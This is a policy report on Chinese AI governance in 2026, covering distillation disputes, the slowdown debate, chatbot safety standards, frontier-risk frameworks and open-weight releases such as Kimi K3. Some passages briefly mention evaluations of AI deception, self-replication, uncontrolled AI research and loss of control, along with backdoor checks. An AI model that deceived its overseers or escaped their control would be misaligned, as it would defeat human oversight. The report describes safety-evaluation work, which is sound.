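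Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and American officials accused the company of distilling leading American models to build it. Some spoke of investigations and sanctions for intellectual property theft. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. CSET, which translated the remarks as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, described them as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations about K3.

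The ministry said the charge had no factual or legal basis. It pointed out that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones and that some were ahead in certain abilities, which would be hard to explain if Chinese companies only copied. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to China's open models.

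None of this settles whether Moonshot distilled American models. A company can release a model soon after its rivals do and still have trained it on the outputs of their earlier models. A lead in front-end coding, the ministry's example, does not rule out copying in other areas. Outsiders also can't easily check the accusation, because the best evidence would be in the American companies' records of who sent which requests.

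On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American developers. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) again denied the accusation the next day, but this time spent more of its reply defending distillation. It called distillation a neutral method used worldwide, including by American companies, and said it helps poorer countries share in AI's benefits. It also accused Washington of double standards, since American companies were free to use and distil China's open models.

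The comparison is not quite fair, because a company that publishes its weights generally expects others to build on them, whereas the American companies' terms had forbidden what they were complaining about. The ministry replied that such terms are themselves unfair, and singled out broad geographic restrictions in user agreements.

This defence gives Beijing a reason to keep tolerating open release that is unrelated to its view of the risks. The ministry used Chinese open models as evidence that China shares its technology while the United States tries to monopolize it. That claim would be harder to make if Beijing had stopped companies from publishing their best models.

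### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after the agencies' advisory, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. But Amodei also urged Washington to tighten chip export controls on China and act against distillation, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese readers therefore saw his call for caution alongside measures that the commerce ministry had just condemned as suppression.

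Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. It warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", using Xi's own vocabulary to argue against American restrictions. The People's Daily website republished another Global Times article on the essay, as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), in which an expert called Amodei's remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless".

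On 18 September, Global Times made its case at greater length in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Chinese analysts argued there that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. They said testing and outside audits would cost these companies little but could hold back smaller competitors. The reporters also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was buying enormous amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work.

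Some of this criticism is also made outside China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official whom the reporters quoted, also suspected the companies of trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic had not slowed down, but that does not show that Amodei was insincere, because someone who thinks a slowdown works only if competitors join it has little reason to start alone. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused. For him, controls on China could be part of a safety plan, because a longer lead would give American companies more room to be careful, but to Beijing the same plan looks like a request that China stay behind.

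President Trump made it easier for Beijing to see foreign calls for AI restraint as containment. On 14 September he dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said of the American lead that "whoever wins AI wins."

Chinese ministries were more restrained than the newspapers. When asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. He did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

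One report of a harsher reply from the commerce ministry is probably mistaken. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, writes that the ministry called the essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. The words closely match the ministry's reply on distillation, published three days before the essay appeared. Without that quotation, the official response Stan describes comes mainly from a tabloid and the researchers it interviewed.

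The argument returned in December, when Amodei said that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He doubted that a halt would last and preferred broader ways of slowing AI, such as chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Global Times ran a commentary whose headline called this "self-interest, not safety". On the same day, Ma reported approvingly that Chinese companies were setting stricter conditions for releasing their own best models. One expert in that article praised the companies' sense of responsibility, and another said there was reasonable agreement that AI's risks should be taken seriously. Global Times seems to object less to restraint than to Americans deciding who should exercise it.

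### Would Beijing accept mutual limits but not act alone?

Some evidence supports the first half of this claim. China agreed with the United States on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on an incident channel in 2026. When the commerce ministry rejected the distillation charge, it also offered "constructive and professional" talks on equal terms. If Yuyuan Tantian described the negotiators' aims correctly, some Chinese officials also want reporting duties with deadlines and consequences, which would bind China as well.

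But an agreement to talk or to report accidents does not limit what companies may build or publish. Beijing has not publicly proposed a mutual limit of that kind, and Washington has not offered one. Amodei suggested bringing China under similar restrictions on the pace of development, but he does not speak for the American government. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for coordination. Xi could therefore support cooperation with little risk that Trump would ask him for a major concession.

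The second half of the claim is too broad. China already requires public chatbots to pass tests before launch, and it did not wait for other countries to do the same. But those rules serve the Party's interest in controlling information. There is much less reason to think Beijing would slow work on its most capable models for global safety while American companies kept going. Amodei takes nearly the same position on behalf of American companies.

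### Does China use the talks mainly to resist American controls?

The Chinese government has certainly tried to. It objected to restrictions at the Geneva meeting, and it had already complained in Xi's 2023 Initiative on AI governance about "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries. In both distillation statements, the ministry paired its call for dialogue with a warning against sanctions. The AI talks run through a trade channel under He Lifeng, where negotiators can easily connect them with tariffs and chips. Beijing has also been building institutions in which Washington has less influence. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Ma presents as an alternative to technological blockades.

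This evidence doesn't fully support the word "mainly". The Americans also put a trade negotiator in charge, and Bessent linked the safety talks to competition just as openly. In the interview about military AI, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The points the two sides have agreed on concern incidents and risks, and Yuyuan Tantian's three topics for November include neither chips nor distillation.

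The timing of the Shenzhen meeting also counts against the claim. AsiaOne reports that three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. If Xi had wanted the talks mainly to get controls lifted, he might have held back on safety until Washington gave way, but he still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. Similarly, when China's commerce ministry warned in September that it would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, it did not threaten to leave the dialogue.

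## What has the state done to manage frontier risks at home?

China's binding AI rules mostly concern what public chatbots write. The state has so far relied on voluntary standards, industry promises and frameworks from research institutes to address the risks of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Companies must test a chatbot before they offer it to the Chinese public, but very little of that testing deals with the dangers Xi described in Shanghai.

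### What must a company do before it launches a chatbot?

Lawyers call the procedure under the 2023 Measures a "dual filing", because companies file both the algorithm and the generative AI service with the CAC. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, developers have to disclose, among other things, how they manage risk, protect data and moderate content, how people oversee the system, and how it performed in assessments of accuracy and cybersecurity. The authorities enforce the filing duty, and the guide's account of "high-stakes enforcement" in 2026 begins with public services that had not completed the filing.

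Companies carry out the main security assessment themselves. In February 2024 TC260 explained how to do it and told companies to submit the report with their filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later turned these instructions into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

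To follow the standard, a company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates it every month. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and has people check the answers. It then repeats the test with automatic checks, such as keyword lists. In both rounds, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The table shows how the standard groups the risks and the minimum number of questions for each group.

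| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
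| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Wrong or useless medical or financial information |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and companies decide what the rest of the bank covers. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, whose required topics all come from the first two rows of the table. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

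The standard's 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of control. Questions about making nerve gas could count under terrorism or national security, and a careful company might include a few. But the standard doesn't require any, so a company could pass without learning whether its model would help someone make nerve gas. The pass mark is also too low for this kind of danger. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon one time in ten, a user can get them by asking repeatedly.

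The standard's cybersecurity measures protect the model itself from attackers. Companies must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and watch for inputs designed to manipulate them. These measures do not show whether an attacker could use the model against someone else.

The rules on training data could matter most for open weights, because data filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after release. Companies must reject any source if more than 5 percent of the content they sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter whatever they keep. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the risks in the first four rows of the table. Chinese companies already have a procedure for filtering training data on a large scale, but it is not aimed at the weapons data that TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends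 leaving out.

The requirements of February 2024 went slightly further. In one sentence of the general provisions, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to models that could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this. The national standard has no general provisions and no equivalent sentence. The drafters may have dropped it because nobody could measure compliance, but the change narrowed the main text companies test against at a time when officials were expressing more concern in their speeches.

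The standard is legally only a recommendation (*GB/T 45654-2025*). But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would have trouble showing the CAC that its service was safe. CSET's translators are unsure how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

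The legislature first wrote AI into the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment of 28 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision" (translation by the law firm Haynes Boone). AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, pointed out that the article gives companies no new duties.

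The amendment's higher fines do bind companies. According to the Law Library of Congress's *Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other network operators. These fines apply when a company's failure to protect its network has grave results, such as a large data leak. They could apply to an AI company that let hackers into its servers, but publishing a model that helps hackers break into other people's servers is a different act, which Article 20 does not mention.

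Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) called Article 20 a framework, which is fair. Agencies now have a national statute to cite if they want to write detailed rules on AI risk. But they could have written many such rules without it, so the article is better evidence that the legislature is interested in AI risk than that developers' obligations have changed.

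A general AI law could change more. When the amendment passed, Caixin Global (2025) described it as part of a shift towards regulating AI sector by sector without a unified law. The government has since started preparing one, but it had not become law by late November 2026. In October, AI Safety in China reported on several drafts by experts, but these do not bind the government, so it is unclear whether the final law will address frontier risks at all.

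### Standards on the way

The state has been more active in technical standards. TC260 now has a working group for AI safety, and its plan for 2026 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, describes the 90-page report that followed. Most of the report concerns everyday faults, such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control. TC260 proposed eight new standards and wants to write six of them within a year or two.

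The same issue of the newsletter covers binding rules on AI companions, including a ban on AI partners for minors. Chinese regulators can clearly act quickly on a new kind of AI harm when they choose to. Part of the reason they have moved more slowly on the worst frontier risks may be that these are still mostly forecasts and test results, while parents and officials can already see lonely teenagers.

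Another standard covers emergency response. AI Safety in China reports that the standard treats a model sharing hacking techniques as a harmful content problem. Officials grade incidents on four levels, based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. This could help them after an attack, but it is little help if someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has used that ability. The newsletter notes that the standard does not explicitly address frontier risks, though its reporting channels could later be used for them.

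The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the nearest thing to an official frontier test. Earlier versions of its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, covered forbidden content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The version released on 10 February 2026 adds "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. But developers don't have to pass the benchmark to launch a model. Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has also left most of the models anonymous in its published results. Customers therefore can't avoid the models that did badly, and developers feel little public pressure to fix them.

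Official bodies do not agree on how urgent these risks are. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance. Attention has risen since. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on that July's World AI Conference, found that the authorities still focused more on content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that AI laboratories treated safety largely as a matter of compliance. If so, a company's safety staff will work mainly on what the CAC checks.

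### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government AI safety institute to test advanced models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of it and is based on interviews with dozens of people.

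CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a more surprising member, because it is an industrial research body with little previous role in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the experts involved. The association's chief public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, although its website does not list her.

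| | CnAISDA | British and American institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of universities, laboratories and research bodies | New government organizations |
| Main work | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Test models, carry out research and deal with foreign counterparts |
| Resources | No visible staff or budget of its own in mid-2025 | Britain's began with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 staff |
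| Tests models itself | No, though some members do | Yes |

The difference in formal power between CnAISDA and the British and American institutes is smaller than the table might suggest. Britain and the United States did not give their institutes authority to block a release either, and the American institute lost its first director and was renamed within months of President Trump's return to office. But a body that regularly tests models can warn its government if one is dangerous. CnAISDA does no such routine testing, and Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the Chinese government it answers to. Fu said only that it had "government support".

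CnAISDA seems to be aimed mainly at a foreign audience. In mid-2025 its website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions. The network structure also let Beijing avoid choosing among the institutions that wanted to become China's safety institute. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. This gave it a prominent place at a Chinese event, although hosting a discussion is far from testing models.

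CnAISDA has, however, endorsed a call, in a document from its launch, for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Where the English has "proliferation", the Chinese text uses *fenfa*, or distribution. Taken literally, this would matter a great deal for open weights, because a dangerous model can be kept from spreading only before its weights are public. The document does not mention open release or say who should have the power to stop distribution. In an article about the launch, Fu defended open models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her argument is weaker when the problem is a capability that some users want rather than a flaw that the developer wants to fix.

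### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The most detailed Chinese method for deciding when a model is too dangerous is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Neither organization can enforce it, and they meant it as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework is separate from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework.

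The method sorts models into three zones. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line below it serves as an early warning. A model in the green zone has crossed neither. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. For biology, one red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. Evaluators look for signs of this with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which measures practical skill in biological research. A high score is a reason for the developer to investigate further, though it does not prove that a novice could make a weapon.

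The Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the method to a range of models across seven areas of risk and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or for AI that carries out AI research without control, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report in February 2026, with tests of cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

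Version 2.0 of the framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It applies the same six stages to each: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risk and governing the process. Many of its protocols are written for developers who still control access to the model, so Concordia and Z.ai wrote a companion for open models in November 2026.

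Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open models should respond to warning signs earlier than developers of closed ones. They estimate danger from four factors: where people will use a model, who might cause harm with it, which abilities would make that harm possible, and how well society could withstand it. If a closed and an open model are equally good at finding security flaws, only the closed model's developer can reduce the risk by screening requests and banning abusers, so the open model's developer should act at a lower level of ability. This approach would fill a gap in TC260's five-level scheme, which depends partly on uses that nobody knows when the weights are released.

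The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of added risks. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does, and promise to add it if evidence appears. Even if open release doesn't make an AI more likely to escape control, it could make the consequences worse, since nobody can shut down every copy of an open model. The fullest Chinese guide to releasing weights therefore barely addresses one of Xi's main worries about AI.

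Few developers have publicly adopted these methods. The clearest sign that one has is that Z.ai helped write the companion, though by its own account the companion does not offer definitive answers. Chinese companies have also made broader promises. Z.ai signed international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risk, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry, according to Singer and colleagues. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a later text in which signatories are asked to "strengthen the assessment of risks" of misuse in frontier fields. Each company can therefore decide how much assessment is enough, and it faces no legal penalty for breaking its promise.

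Voluntary work can still become policy. The Shanghai laboratory helped draft TC260's 2024 chatbot requirements, so its researchers already have a way to bring their tests into official standards. As a small first step, TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to the list of 31 risks, set a much stricter pass mark for them, and use the existing filing system.

### Has Beijing stopped a model over a frontier risk?

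Chinese authorities are not publicly known to have delayed or barred a model because it might escape control or help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Webster notes that DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out with open weights. The clearest delay over a frontier risk was a company's own decision. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

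Officials may have intervened even though no case is public. Chinese regulators can make requests in private, and a company might prefer to present such a request as its own choice. There is no public evidence that this happened with GLM-5.3. A secret order would do little to guide other developers, who would not know which ability had caused concern or what level of it was unacceptable.

A more serious defence of the government is that it had nothing to stop. The Shanghai laboratory found no model that had crossed a red line in July 2025, and forbidding a release without good evidence of danger would have cost Chinese companies a lot for little benefit. That position was reasonable in 2025 but became harder to hold in August 2026, when Concordia reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk-monitoring platform, according to AI Safety in China. The finding justifies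 a review of the models by someone with authority, though not an automatic ban, because Concordia campaigns for AI safety and sets the threshold itself. Chinese law does not clearly make anyone responsible for such a review.

Beijing could build on its existing rules, which require companies to test and file their chatbots. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing hopes to avoid heavier regulation by managing frontier risks with technical standards and evaluations, which it can revise quickly. In 2025 they judged that China's evaluation of these risks lagged behind America's. CAICT's new tests have narrowed the gap in what Chinese institutions try to measure, but developers still face no fixed consequence for a bad result.

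Even a much better chatbot test would not fully solve the problem of open weights. A developer could fail the test, or never apply for it, and still post the model's files on a foreign website unless another rule prevented it.

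## Which powerful models have been released, and what law applied?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have all published the weights of flagship models since January 2025. In 2026 the weights have often followed soon after the hosted version. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*) and posted the weights four days later. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3 and twelve with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In these cases, an official who became worried only after seeing the hosted model would have had less than two weeks to act before anyone could download it.

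One measure of how advanced these models were is how far they lagged behind closed models. For each model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table shows these lags in days, with a dash for a missing figure.

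| Model | Weights public | Number of weights | Terms | Distance from the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT licence, which allows almost any use | 130 days |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026, by mid-August | – | Open weights | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 June 2026 | 753 billion | MIT licence | 1–4% behind Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, by Z.ai's figures |
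| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own licence, with conditions for large companies | 95 days |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | July or August 2026 | – | Alibaba seeks a share of hosting companies' revenue | – |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | – | Open weights | 6–7 months on hacking ability |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Open to independent deployment | 64 days |

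The date for GLM-5.3 is the month given in a timeline of open models in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026). Z.ai's performance figures for GLM-5.2 appear in 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026), and the model's size appears in AI寒武纪's *GLM-5.2 正式发布*. The two Kimi models are several times larger than the others, but they use only part of their weights at a time. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

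The gap has closed less steadily than the three lags for R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro suggest. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open model from 2024, was only 71 days behind when it came out. The lag also grows between open releases, and by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

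The choice of test matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model first appeared on Moonshot's API, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on a different index, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months in September. The gap was wider on hacking, where the strongest open model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The 64 days are therefore not a good measure of how close the danger of cyberattacks is.

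### What the licences ask of users

A licence sets the developer's own conditions for using a model's files. Chinese developers loosened their licences in 2025. Alibaba had limited the smallest and largest versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that both companies then chose standard permissive licences for Qwen3 and R1, even though these were better models.

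Moonshot, by contrast, has since tightened its license terms. When it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Moonshot kept that condition for K3 and added one for companies that sell access to language models. Such a company must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The new condition has not stopped other companies from hosting K3. Seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day the weights came out.

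These conditions are about money. Moonshot requires users to obey applicable law, but it does not specifically forbid using K3 for hacking or weapons research. Its disclaimer of liability for any damage may protect it against a customer who accepted the licence, but a hospital attacked with the help of K3 would not have agreed to those terms.

### Which models stayed closed?

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It publishes some other models, but its best image and video generators are also closed, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Baidu used to favour closed models too, and its chief executive was one of their most vocal advocates in China. In June 2025, however, the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly.

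Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing model weights several times. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the company published Qwen3 in April 2025 in sizes of up to 235 billion weights but sold the stronger Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In 2026 it withheld the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, and then Qwen 3.7. On 19 July it promised to open Qwen 3.8, and within a month it had resumed releasing weights for its "Max" models. But in November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

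Webster thinks Alibaba most likely closed the top version of Qwen 3.6 for commercial reasons, since its cloud business lets it serve users itself and sell them other services. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical staff wanted to release the weights in full and the managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. These are press reports of a private argument, but they fit the way Alibaba has gone back and forth between open and closed releases.

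The Strategist suggests a political reason for Alibaba's reversal in July, since the company made its promise two days after Xi called for "open source and openness" in Shanghai. The timing fits, but Moonshot had announced K3 only a day before Xi spoke, and competition from an open model near the frontier may also have given Alibaba a good reason to open its own. If Xi's speech did influence Alibaba, the effect did not last, because Qwen4-Max was closed four months later.

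Other companies have had the same argument. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. None of these accounts gives safety as the reason for keeping Doubao or the Qwen models closed. The exception is Z.ai, which delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

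### What law applies to someone who uploads weights?

Under Article 2, the 2023 Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or similar content. Companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service are exempt. The exemption covers research, but also companies that run a model only for their own staff. An API can count as a service, because Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer generative AI through programming interfaces.

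A file of weights produces nothing until someone runs it, so on the most natural reading, a developer who only uploads weights is not providing a service and has none of a provider's duties. This is an inference from the definition, because no article of the Measures expressly permits or forbids publishing weights. A regulator who wanted to reach open releases could argue that posting a model where the Chinese public can download it is part of offering the public a service, but that argument would be strained, and it would be better to write a new rule.

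Kimi K3 shows this in practice, because Moonshot AI both hosts the model and gives it away. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot announced on 16 July that the model was available on its website, in its work and coding products and through its API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The table follows the model through six acts, the last three of which are hypothetical.

| Act | The 2023 Measures | Moonshot's licence |
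|---|---|---|
| Moonshot trains K3 and tests it internally | Exempt | Not relevant |
| Moonshot offers K3 to the Chinese public on its website and API | Apply to Moonshot | Users of official products are free of the conditions for large companies |
| Moonshot posts the weights on Hugging Face | Do not apply, on the natural reading | Sets the terms for everyone who downloads the files |
| A bank in Shanghai runs K3 for its own staff | Exempt | Free, as internal use |
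| A small startup in Beijing builds a public chatbot on K3 | Apply to the startup | Free while its revenue is low |
| A large American cloud company sells access to K3 in the United States | Do not apply | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |

The Beijing startup has the heaviest burden for its size. It did not train K3 and may know little about its training data, yet it is responsible for what its chatbot writes and must put the chatbot through the tests and filing that the CAC expects. Moonshot has the same duties for its own chatbot, but posting the weights adds none. It would therefore make little difference under the Measures if the published weights were more dangerous than the hosted version, for example because they came without Moonshot's filters.

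The Measures still have some indirect influence on open models. Moonshot has to make its hosted K3 acceptable to the Chinese authorities, and any compliance it achieves through training stays in the published weights. Webster observes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built in. People abroad who download them can therefore be affected by Chinese content rules that do not apply to them.

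None of the main rules on AI services required Moonshot to ask for permission before it posted K3. A developer that uploads a model is still subject to criminal law and to claims that its training data infringed someone's copyright. Export law, which is separate from the Measures, can also apply to technology that leaves China.

American law did not stop the release either, although Hugging Face is an American company. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that the US government had no legal tool for controlling weights. By then some people in Washington wanted to ban open models based on their country of origin.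 Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that the government had debated a ban and decided against one.

### How have official plans supported open source?

The Chinese government was promoting open source long before anyone in China had a powerful language model to release. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 encouraged "open source and openness", the phrase that Xi used nine years later. The State Council wanted universities, companies and government to pool data, equipment and talent for national development. It cannot have been thinking of today's models because, as Webster points out, the Google paper that led to large language models had come out only days before.

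The phrase has stayed broad. Before ChatGPT, Chinese state media used it for cloud computing and datasets, among other things, and in March 2026 Xinhua used it for the design of AI chips. The 2021 Five-Year Plan similarly encouraged institutions to publish their software code to speed up science and technology. It is therefore easy to read too much into an official endorsement, since a company could satisfy most of these texts by sharing developer tools and small models while keeping its best model private.

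State support for open-source AI became more concrete in 2025. In July the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promoted open-source AI across borders. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which encouraged academic organizations to count open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing researchers. This could matter a good deal to young scientists, because Chinese academic institutions work under state direction and careers there have long depended on publications. But it offers much less to a company like DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues also found local governments offering money and other help to AI projects that work with open-source communities.

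None of these government plans gave developers a right to publish weights or required them to. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 comes closest to describing the actual policy. It called an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI", but also asked governments to respect companies' independent choices on matters such as intellectual property. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had made a similar point in People's Daily in May 2025, calling open and closed source the "two legs" of the industry. Alibaba's changes of course during 2026 were consistent with both texts.

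### Would scholars' draft laws make open release easier?

Chinese legal scholars have proposed more specific help for providers of open-source AI. The best known proposal is the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, from a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It is unofficial. Cheung and Wang stress that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it, and its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Under the April 2024 version, people who provide AI free and as open source could have their legal liability reduced or removed if they showed that they had taken suitable safety measures and had a compliance system that met national standards.

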